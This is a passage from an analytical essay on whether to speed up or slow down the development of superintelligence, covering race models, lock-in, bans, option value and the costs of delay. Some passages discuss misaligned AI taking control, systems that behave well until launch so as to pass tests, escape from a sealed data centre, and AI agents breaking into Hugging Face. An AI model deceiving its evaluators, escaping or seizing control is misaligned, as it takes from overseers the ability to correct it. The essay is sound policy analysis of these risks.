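Those agreements are hard to enforce, and advocates of a slowdown acknowledge that better algorithms will probably make inspection harder. Penalties would have to be severe enough to outweigh the hope of a decisive advantage, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties beyond economic sanctions. The draft treaty and Plan A are attempts to fill in the details. An agreement between two governments might not be enough. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.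 If any of these projects could build superintelligence, the level of risk would depend on the least cautious one.

A country could also threaten its rival's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state would sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but are unsure whether anyone should try it. If data centres became too secure to hack, states would have only missiles left, which carry the same risk of a mistaken attack as Plan A. Algorithms would also keep improving, so the threat could not work forever.

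Some cooperation makes sense even between countries that keep racing. Nobody gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so a country that discovers a better way to align AI has a selfish reason to share it, and sharing it requires no inspections. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

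### Speeding up to gain a lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race now so that it can be cautious later. In 2024 he argued that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" some of that lead, for instance by doing extra work on alignment during an intelligence explosion. He argued that it could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei's wish to slow down while keeping the lead depends on having the same spare time.

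The models partly support Aschenbrenner. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader with a longer head start can take more safety precautions. In Currie's model, a leader that is far enough ahead can choose the level of risk that is best for society and still win. In one of Currie's examples, the chance of survival falls from about 67% to 25% if the leader has only half the lead this requires. But Currie could not say what such a lead would correspond to in practice.

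However, the models show the advantage of having a lead, which speeding up does not necessarily produce. In the case where the rival would have gone slowly, it might notice the country racing and speed up enough to cut the country's chance of winning from 80% to 60%. Even if the chance of a safe outcome stays at 70%, racing is then worth 0.42 + 0.28*v*, compared with 0.45 + 0.45*v* for going slowly. Racing is worse for every *v* above zero. It is better only for a country that would rather see a catastrophe than its rival's safe victory, which was roughly the meaning of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

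Speeding up also uses some of the time a lead is supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. A country that doubles its speed will know less about safety at every level of capability than if it had not hurried, unless it later pauses long enough to recover that time.

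Even a real lead could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume America could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. They doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over a technology that many leaders still regard as science fiction. But they think an attack becomes much more likely if one side can see the other's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. That is when Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to slow down and use its lead to work on safety.

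## How haste or delay could lock in a bad future

Aschenbrenner and his critics both fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Few regimes have gone even a century without major changes, so anyone who expects a future one to be permanent has to explain how AI would make that possible.

### Why advanced AI could make an institution last

The most detailed explanation of how lock-in could happen is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a complex set of values, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They go through the usual reasons why institutions change or collapse and consider whether each would still apply if AIs did the work.

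Leaders die, and their successors want different things. An institution could avoid this change by filling every post with copies of the same AI, which does not age.

Successors also reinterpret the rules, because founders cannot foresee every case. An institution could store an AI that understood what its founders meant and consult it about each new case. If an AI's values drifted after long service, the institution could replace it with a fresh copy.

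Records decay, but computers can compare several copies and correct the errors. Suppose each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, an error remains only if two copies change, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 10^17.

Finally, institutions can fall to rebellion or invasion. Loyal AIs could watch for rebellion without getting tired or changing sides. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together and gave it the means to defend itself, no one would be strong enough to overthrow it.

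If an institution has a chance *p* of collapsing in any year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% a year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, *p* must be about one in ten million. Even if AI removed every other cause of collapse, a single one that remained at 1% a year would almost certainly keep the institution from lasting that long.

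The argument also assumes that people can make AIs reliably pursue a chosen goal, and that nobody strong enough to resist is left out. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the long-term effects of AI, called lock-in a weak point of his own case that this century may be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he described his discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* expanded those notes into a proper argument, but mainly about what would be possible. It does not show that anyone will want to freeze their values, or will get far enough ahead to do so.

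### Locked in, or only hard to reverse

*What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, includes a broad one in which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Riedel uses a narrower definition, in which values are locked in if a single AGI-based authority has the final say over everything and its values never change.

Many decisions are hard to reverse but not locked in under either definition. A law with a 3% chance of repeal each year will probably last more than two decades, and some of the people it harms will die before it ends. But later generations will have many chances to repeal it. Under lock-in, there would be almost no chances, either because nobody is left to try or because something capable of stopping them does so.

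### Haste: losing control to AI

Human extinction would be permanent even without an institution to enforce it. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10% to 30%. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but even 10% is high for an outcome that nobody could correct.

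People might also survive but lose control to a misaligned AI. Everything that would help a human institution preserve its values would help the AI preserve its own, since it too could copy itself, correct errors in its memory and watch for rebellion. Haste makes this loss of control more likely if it leaves researchers less time to find out what an AI's values are.

People could even give up control on purpose. Late in 2026, critics began to use the word "handoverism" for plans to let AIs take charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz suspects that the AI companies' plans amount to this, even though most of their leaders know the public does not want it. He quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who claims that organisations keep "giving more of oneself" to AI because those that do succeed. If roon is right, competition could push companies and governments to hand over decisions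 to AIs before anyone has checked whether the AIs can be trusted with them.

Some proposals aim to prevent this. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI and keeping well-behaved systems far enough ahead to contain any others. Mowshowitz says that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know how to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, wants companies to report to the government how much of their development AI already does. Mowshowitz thinks every other plan he knows of, except not building superintelligence, leads to a handover or something at least as bad.

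### Haste: a takeover by the leading project

An aligned superintelligence could still be aligned with the wrong people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this danger "human takeover", meaning that whoever controls superintelligence uses it to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with enough capable and obedient AIs would need far fewer of them. The danger could come from an elected president or the head of a company as well as from a foreign enemy.

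Haste makes a bad future more likely to be locked in if a project gets far ahead before legislatures and courts have decided who may give its AIs orders. Delay helps only if they use the extra time to decide. A government could also use a slowdown to take control of the leading project, which Bostrom counts among the risks of a moratorium.

### Haste: too many decisions at once

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that alignment does not settle everything. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. In 2025 they estimated that models were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and that the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would make the amount of research AI can do grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI contributes as much research as people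 do, the total would grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

In one thought experiment, the last hundred years happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Because people don't think any faster, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

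During the acceleration, governments would have to decide how to handle new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Some of these decisions could become hard to reverse. The first company to claim the resources of an asteroid belt could use them to defend its claim. If a government gave the vote to AIs that can copy themselves, the new voters might soon outnumber everyone who wanted to reconsider.

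Some remedies will work only if people start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite agreements to share power after AGI and reforms of slow-moving institutions. Such an agreement is easier to reach while nobody knows who will win, because afterwards the winner has little reason to sign. They also recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies, and testing AI tools for negotiation and decision-making before governments need them.

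This is a good argument for preparation, but it only partly supports delay. The rush of decisions comes from a fast takeoff, and an intelligence explosion in 2040 could be as hectic as one in 2030. A longer timeline would help if people used the extra years to prepare, and acceleration takes those years away.

### Delay: a ban that never ends

Few advocates of a ban want it to last forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They don't think the only options are to build superintelligence now or never, and they want people to take the time to build it properly.

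But the people who start a ban do not decide when it ends. Bostrom fears that a mass movement might stigmatize superintelligence, and that stigma could outlast the reasons for the ban. If the ban were worldwide, no country could show the others what benefits they were missing. Officials might also hesitate to lift it, because they would be blamed for any disaster that followed, while nobody could identify the patients who would have lived if the ban had ended sooner.

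Success with weaker AI could also reduce the pressure to lift a ban. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will soon slow by 90%. It might then make sense to wait fifty years for safer superintelligence, because the wait would harm existing people no more than a delay of under ten years would today. People could revisit that choice later. In his models, even people who no longer died would usually launch superintelligence eventually, as long as it made life much better, safety kept improving and they cared somewhat less about the distant future than the near future.

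A ban enforced by people is therefore hard to reverse but not locked in. Voters change their minds, governments fall, and countries leave treaties. The ban would come closer to lock-in if its enforcers had AIs capable of running a lasting institution. Scher and colleagues would stop AI development well below that level, but Plan A's expert-level AIs might let whoever controlled the agreement keep it in force against everyone else's wishes.

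### Delay: enforcement that becomes oppressive

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. During the pause, companies could still sell access to their existing models, make those models more secure, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

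Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing such a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made much the same objection to stopping superintelligence.

Hodak's reply is exaggerated for the pause's first years. The biggest training runs need huge data centres, and inspectors can watch those without watching ordinary people. But the objection gets stronger with time. Scher and colleagues' draft would leave owners of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to keep unmonitored owners from gaining capability. If a ban on research slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, the limit would have to fall that far in about seven years. The limit may start with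 a wide safety margin, but inspectors would eventually have to look into offices and homes or accept more risk.

Some critics think controls are already spreading beyond training. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) accuses foreign-policy hawks and safety activists, in its subheading, of trying to stop companies from running open-weight AI on their own computers. Such a rule would affect many more people than a limit on giant training runs.

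A ban also has to end, or at least change, before enforcement becomes this intrusive. That is a reason to give the inspectors' powers an expiry date, even if the ban has none. Legislators would then have to renew the powers openly instead of letting them grow unnoticed.

### Delay: secret and military programmes

If a ban stops public work, the only developers left will be those who can hide or who have a government's permission. *williamkiely's Shortform* quotes Hassabis worrying about the period after a moratorium. He said that the few leading developers now know one another, but that a programmer in a garage might later have the computing power of a data centre, and "you'd be beholden to random actors".

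Under a ban, a military programme that kept working towards AGI would pose a greater risk of lock-in than a lone programmer, because it already belongs to an organisation that can use force. Few outsiders would see its mistakes or learn whom its AIs obeyed. If it reached AGI while everyone else obeyed the ban, its lead could be much larger than any company's today, so a ban meant to prevent a takeover could make one easier.

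This risk depends on how long the ban lasts and how many chips the inspectors miss. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade, which suggests that a slowdown of a few years carries little of this risk. The risk could grow considerably over several decades. Exempting military programmes from a ban would make the danger arrive sooner, because those programmes would not need to hide.

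### "The best chance to jump"

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted to LessWrong on 30 November 2026, wolajacy (2026) makes the opposite objection to a pause, that afterwards nobody might be able to build superintelligence at all. wolajacy argues that never building it would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom makes the same point about ordinary mortality, but wolajacy adds a reason why the chance to build it might not come again.

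According to the essay, cheaper chips and rising investment are the two basic drivers of AI progress. Investment has built up enormous momentum, and progress no longer looks exponential once spending is taken into account. Investors are also easily scared. The essay's example is the crisis around Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A pause would break the momentum and probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. Only cheaper chips would then drive progress.

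This account of how a pause would affect investment is plausible, at least if the pause were long or had no end date. A pause like the one Hendrycks proposes might do less damage, because companies could keep earning money from existing models. But an AI winter is a delay, and the essay's argument only works if the delay is close to permanent. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times.

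Even the reduced progress wolajacy expects would eventually make up for the lost money. Suppose a pause cuts spending on AI to a tenth. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, the smaller budget will buy as much as the old one after about nine years. If algorithms also improve 1.5-fold a year, similar results will be affordable after about three and a half years. A hundredfold cut would double these times. Chips might get cheaper more slowly without AI companies to buy them, but progress would have to stop almost completely for the chance to disappear.

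The essay is also hard to reconcile with premise 2. If a pause frightens investors away, fewer chips pile up and fewer competitors enter, so there is less reason to fear a sudden jump when it ends. If the boom survives the pause, so does the chance to build superintelligence. The two fears can both come true only at different times, for instance if a long AI winter ends when chips have become so cheap that almost anyone can build AGI. Anyone who uses both fears to argue against a pause has to specify how long the pause would last.

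Yudkowsky and Soares would question rushing to build superintelligence at all, since the chance to build it is worth nothing if it kills everyone. The essay assumes only a "moderate" risk. If Irving's 50% estimate is right, its readers could share wolajacy's fear of missing the chance and still want to wait.

### Comparing the routes

Only the loss of control has estimates that anyone could put in a table. The other entries are judgements based on the arguments above.

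| Route | Likelihood | Permanence | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to AI | 10% to 50% in the estimates above | Permanent if people die out, probably also if AI takes over | Almost none |
| Takeover by the leading project | Unknown; rises with the size of its lead | Could be permanent once obedient AIs replace soldiers and officials | Good before that point, poor afterwards |
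| Bad early precedents | High for some kind of mistake | Varies greatly | Fair, unless the winners can block reform |
| Ban that never ends | Low while there is no agreement to ban anything | Decades, perhaps longer with AI enforcement | Fair while people run the enforcement |
| Oppressive enforcement | Low at first, rising as training gets cheaper | As long as the ban, or longer if officials keep their powers | Fair in democracies, worse elsewhere |
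| Secret or military programme | Low for a few years, rising over decades | Permanent if the programme takes over | Good if inspectors find it in time |

The worst results of haste are more permanent than the most likely results of delay, because people can campaign against a ban they regret, but a misaligned superintelligence may kill those who would want to undo it. The main exception is a secret programme, which could make delay lead to the same permanent outcomes as haste.

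Only the part of the 10% to 50% risk that extra time would remove counts against haste, because most of these dangers exist whenever anyone builds superintelligence. A slowdown that lowered the chance of losing control from 30% to 20% would still be a mistake if it added more than ten percentage points of equally permanent danger, for example by helping a secret military programme to win. A short slowdown seems unlikely to add that much danger, but this is much less clear for a ban lasting several decades.

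The likelihood of a ban is also changing. Hendrycks said the American midterm elections had given politicians room to discuss a pause openly. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. But voters who dislike a data centre next door may not want to stop AI, and it was still unclear what the new Congress would do.

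### One project or several

The race models imply that a single project is better because it would have no rivals to outrun. But if that project succeeded, it could become the one authority with the final say. To meet Riedel's definition of lock-in, it would then only have to keep its values from changing.

OpenAI says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and that it wants many companies to succeed rather than one to win a race. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who opposed a slowdown, argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development*. Both companies would lose business if a government gave the work to a single project, but their argument could still be right.

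Suppose, using invented numbers, that several competing projects run a 30% risk of losing control of AI and, if they keep control, a 5% risk that one of them seizes power. A single project halves the first risk to 15% but raises the second to 20%. The total risk is then 1 − (0.70 × 0.95), or 33.5%, with several projects and 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, with one. The higher risk of a power seizure nearly cancels the benefit of the lower risk of losing control. If outside checks reduced the single project's risk of seizing power to 10%, its total risk would fall to 23.5%, making it clearly better than several projects.

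Whether to accelerate AI under controlled conditions depends heavily on who can stop the project's leaders. Several governments could own the project together and keep its chips in different countries, so that none of them could run its largest systems alone. Outsiders could inspect its AIs for hidden loyalties, and other developers could keep access to models good enough to check its work. Each of these would slow the project or make its secrets easier to steal. These arrangements would also have to be in place before the project built a superintelligence, because leaders who already controlled one could refuse them.

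## What irreversibility implies about when to act

Economists have studied the timing of irreversible decisions since the 1970s, starting with decisions about forests and roads. They found that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay a choice that nobody can undo. This result can support the case for caution about AI, but it holds only under conditions that AI may not meet.

### The value of waiting to learn

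The result comes from two papers. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) deals with the development of natural land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. Officials who wait can still build the road next year, but once they build it, they lose the forest for good.

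Planners often estimate the average benefit of each course and choose the highest. This makes them build too often, because it ignores what they will know later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains why with a model of two periods. Let *B* be the value of having the road in the second period and *N* the value of having the forest instead. Planners don't know either value at first, but they learn both before the second period begins. If they have waited, they can then choose whichever is larger. If they rely on averages, they settle on one course in advance. The difference between the two is the option value of waiting:

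option value = E[max(*B*, *N*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*N*]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can do at least as well as someone who chose before. It is zero if nothing they learn could change the choice. The result does not depend on a dislike of risk, so it applies even to planners who care only about averages.

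Waiting has this value only if it brings information and leaves the choice open. Fisher points out that each condition is worthless without the other. A halt to AI that also stopped safety research would bring little information, and a halt that nobody could ever lift would make any new information useless.

Even when both conditions hold, waiting may be wrong. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's own warning that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, which planners weigh against its costs as usual. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

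The result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road, and can fail when people choose how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept less at one time in return for more at another.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful superintelligence is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and a world without superintelligence 20. A system built now has a 70% chance of success. Waiting reveals whether the system is safe, but lowers the value of the outcome by 5 if developers then build it.

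| Plan | Value if the system is safe (70%) | Value if it is dangerous (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Wait, then build whatever happens | 95 | −5 | 65 |
| Wait, then build only if it is safe | 95 | 20 | 72.5 |
| Never build | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Someone who ignores the chance to learn builds now, because the value of doing so is 70, compared with 65 for waiting and 20 for the remaining option. But a developer who waits can avoid building a dangerous system, which raises the value of waiting from 65 to 72.5. This option value of 7.5 exceeds the 5 lost by waiting, so waiting is better by 2.5.

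That margin is small, and several things could erase it. If the chance of success were above 80%, building now would be better even with a perfect test. If the test passes every safe system but misses some dangerous ones, waiting is better only if the test catches more than two-thirds of the dangerous ones. A dangerous system that behaves well until launch could easily pass such a test.

Developers might also lose the option for good while they wait, for example because a ban becomes permanent. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting is better only if

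(1 − *q*) × 72.5 + *q* × 20 > 70,

which means that *q* must be below about 5%. The threshold depends heavily on how good life would be without superintelligence. If that world is worth 50 instead of 20, waiting is worth 81.5, and it remains better until the chance of losing the option reaches about 37%. People who agree completely about the technology can therefore disagree about whether to wait, because some of them think much better of the world as it is.

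### Both choices may be permanent

Irreversibility by itself favours neither building nor waiting. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's benefits and costs can both be irreversible. In the example, building is always permanent, while waiting is permanent with probability *q*. If *q* were 100%, waiting would not keep any option open, and developers would face an ordinary gamble between 70 and 20.

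Waiting could also end in another permanent disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total extinction risk if AI risk is high relative to the other risks, and to increase it if AI risk is relatively low. Extinction is permanent whatever its cause, so choosing between acceleration and delay requires estimates of both AI risk and the other risks.

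Controlled conditions could make building less permanent. Suppose developers build now, and their controls let them shut down some dangerous systems in time and return to the world worth 20. If the controls always worked, building now would be worth 76, more than waiting. The controls would have to stop about 42% of dangerous systems to make building now as good as waiting for a perfect test. An imperfect test makes waiting less valuable, so the controls would not have to work as often. If the test catches 80% of dangerous systems, for example, controls that stop about 21% are enough, even if developers who wait can use the same controls on the systems the test misses. Relying on such controls is the best way to reconcile acceleration with option value. It assumes people can reverse the launch, so it fails if they can't switch off the most dangerous systems.

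### When only building teaches

In the example, developers learn whether the system is safe just by waiting. But they may learn little about a system that doesn't exist yet. Fisher and Hanemann call it "dependent learning" when only development produces the information. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, whereas biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down. If people can learn about AI only by building it, there is a stronger case for building some of it.

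AI safety is partly like the oil well and partly like the forest. Researchers need systems to study, but Amodei thinks they can still learn a great deal from existing ones, while Bostrom expects the biggest gains only once AGI exists. Fisher and Hanemann add that the amount of development needed to get the information matters. If a small amount provides most of it, dependent learning justifies one exploratory well rather than a whole oil field.

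Businesses face a smaller version of this problem when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying at once, waiting, and running a limited pilot. A firm that runs a pilot learns how to use AI in its own work and can still decide against full deployment, while a firm that only waits learns nothing about its own organisation. According to the paper, a plan with several stages is a real option only if the firm has a credible right to go further, a limit on what it can lose, and a meaningful decision to make later.

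Testing AGI in a sealed data centre works as a pilot only if the system can't escape and the company could still decide not to launch. An escape could cause losses without limit, and the company has no meaningful decision to make if competition means it will launch whatever the tests show. A smaller or weaker system would make a better pilot, though its results might not apply to AGI.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the best policy when people learn both by building and by waiting. Earlier economic models allowed only one or the other. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. A firm decides in each period how far to scale it up and can never scale it back down. The firm gains more than society if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly, so it is too eager to scale up. It may also know things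 that the regulator doesn't.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit". This policy caps how much the technology may grow in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns more. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows. If the firm chooses to go slower, it is probably because it knows something worrying, and society benefits from its caution too. Among policies with this worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway, provided the number of possible technology levels is finite.

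Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a rough version of such a limit. An agency could only extend that wait, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap can also let a firm go faster when the news is good. But their model has no rival country and assumes the regulator wants what is best for society. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a lot from building them. Under the letter's proposal, developers would build a powerful system only once they were confident its effects would be positive. If most of that confidence has to come from building, this condition could hold AI back forever. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo finished this version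 of their paper in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if nothing had gone wrong, that would not prove that continuing to build was a wise gamble given what people knew in 2023.

### Stopping before the danger is visible

Scher and colleagues set their low limit on training as a precaution, and they use the same reasoning to answer people who would rather pause later. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so governments that plan to stop just before that point might stop too late, and then they may not get another chance. If they stop earlier than necessary, they can resume.

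Like the forest example, this argument holds only if governments can resume development and learn something useful during the pause. It is also unclear when the argument starts to apply. Researchers could not predict dangerous capabilities in 2020 either, so the same argument would have justified stopping then, and nobody would have learned anything from the models that followed. The argument might also have justified halting the industrial revolution.

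Scher and colleagues can reply that earlier mistakes with AI were small enough to correct, and that the next ones may not be. This is a fair answer, but it depends on an estimate of how close the danger is, which they say nobody can predict well. Uncertainty alone therefore isn't enough reason for a government to stop this year rather than next year. The chance that the next step is irreversible has to be high enough to outweigh the benefits and knowledge people would miss by not taking it.

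### Whether safety research makes use of the time

The Arrow, Fisher and Henry result covers using time to find out whether a system is dangerous, but researchers can also use time to make a dangerous system safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how productive safety research would have to be for this to work. Gan considers a regulator who promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will come more than a year late. The year represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

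In Gan's scenario, going from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes for any policy to keep the danger under the ceiling with no more than a year of delay.

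Gan suggests spending all the computing power on safety first and then following the original schedule. This is possible because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can do research at its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The growth in chips that makes advocates of acceleration fear an overhang would thus leave more computing power for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this policy works, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

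These results show how much waiting could achieve, but Gan took his main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements and acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. The results also depend on early safety methods still working on later, stronger models, which advocates of a long halt doubt. If research achieves little, delay can do harm, because a dangerous model stays in use for longer and the steps to stronger models remain as risky.

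### What waiting gives up in a race

An irreversible race weakens the case for waiting only to the extent that waiting gives up influence over the result. In the earlier example, suppose that a developer who waits risks being overtaken by a rival, who will then build superintelligence without a test. If the rival is just as likely to succeed and its success is just as good for the world, the result is worth 70, the same as building now, so waiting is better however likely the rival is to overtake. If the rival's chance of success is only 50%, waiting is better only while the chance of being overtaken is below about 11%. If the rival's success is also worth only half as much, that threshold falls to about 5%.

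The relevant probability is how much waiting raises the chance of losing influence. A rival that would build superintelligence whatever the first developer did is a danger under either plan. A developer with a nine-month lead may give up very little by waiting three months, even if nobody can ever call off the race. A developer who is overtaken can still share safety methods, and its government can still negotiate. Waiting reduces influence most when two careless rivals are almost tied, but building now would then probably also mean launching without a test.

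### "It is coming anyway"

Some advocates of acceleration skip these comparisons. The clearest statement of this view is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It argues that people discover technologies in an order they do not control. For example, two inventors independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray also filed papers with the patent office for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The paper acknowledges that countries have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, but argues that nuclear power had substitutes and cloning offers no quick advantage. It predicts that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if the technology offers an overwhelming advantage. It concludes that full automation is inevitable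 and that it is desirable "to accelerate, rather than delay, the inevitable".

Inevitability does not support that conclusion. A baby's birth is inevitable late in a pregnancy, but doctors don't deliver every baby two months early. Even if an event is certain, the best date for it depends on whether it would go better or worse if it happened earlier. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology, so they need a separate reason to choose an early date.

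Inevitability does make waiting less valuable, however. In the earlier example, waiting was valuable because developers could refuse to build a dangerous system. If somebody will build it anyway, that benefit disappears, and waiting is worth only 65 unless people use the time to make the system safer. If they can repair more than one in six of the systems that would otherwise have been dangerous, waiting is again the better choice. Even if they can repair none, waiting is better as long as the chance that superintelligence is inevitable is below one in three.

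That chance is hard to estimate from history. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that governments made renewable energy competitive by subsidising it early. He argues that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, for instance by developing defences against hacking before better ways to hack. He also objects that the claim cannot be disproved, because its defenders can say that any technology people did without must not have offered a decisive advantage. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, similarly conclude that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about technological change. In his *Shortform*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit adds that humanity's poor record of coordination may not last, because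 humanity could become better at acting deliberately.

One of Drago's objections, that people who really believed in inevitability would not need to push, is weaker because someone can believe that an event is certain and still want it to happen sooner. The better objection is that the more convincing the evidence of simultaneous discovery, the less difference any single developer makes to the world by hurrying. If Bell had not applied for his patent, the world would hardly have had to wait for the telephone, because Gray was ready too.

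Keller, who believes more strongly than most that technology shapes society, notes in *Water Above the Ocean* that Mechanize's founders defend inevitability at length but spend only a paragraph and a half on why the result would be good. There they promise great wealth and medical cures for billions of people alive today. If those benefits are large enough, they may justify hurrying, but they would justify it just as well if superintelligence were avoidable.

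## What a year of delay costs, and to whom

About 62 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean losing tens of millions of people it could have saved. But 1% of the eight billion people alive is 80 million, so a year's delay could still save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

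### Background risk and transition risk

Background risk is the danger that accumulates with each year of waiting for superintelligence. Transition risk is the one-time danger of introducing it, which waiting reduces if safety research succeeds. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would add as much danger as it removed.

Suppose a launch today has a 30% chance of killing everyone, safety research lowers this risk by a tenth each year, and background risk is 1% a year. Waiting a year raises the chance of surviving both dangers from 70% to about 72%. Once the launch risk is down to 5%, launching is better than waiting, because another year would lower that risk only to 4.5% and the chance of surviving both dangers would fall from 95% to about 94.5%.

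The size of the background risk depends on whether we consider the survival of individuals or of humanity. One person can die of heart disease or in a car crash, but humanity dies out only if something kills everyone, such as an engineered pandemic. Individuals therefore have far more to lose by waiting than humanity does.

### Fourteen hundred years against forty

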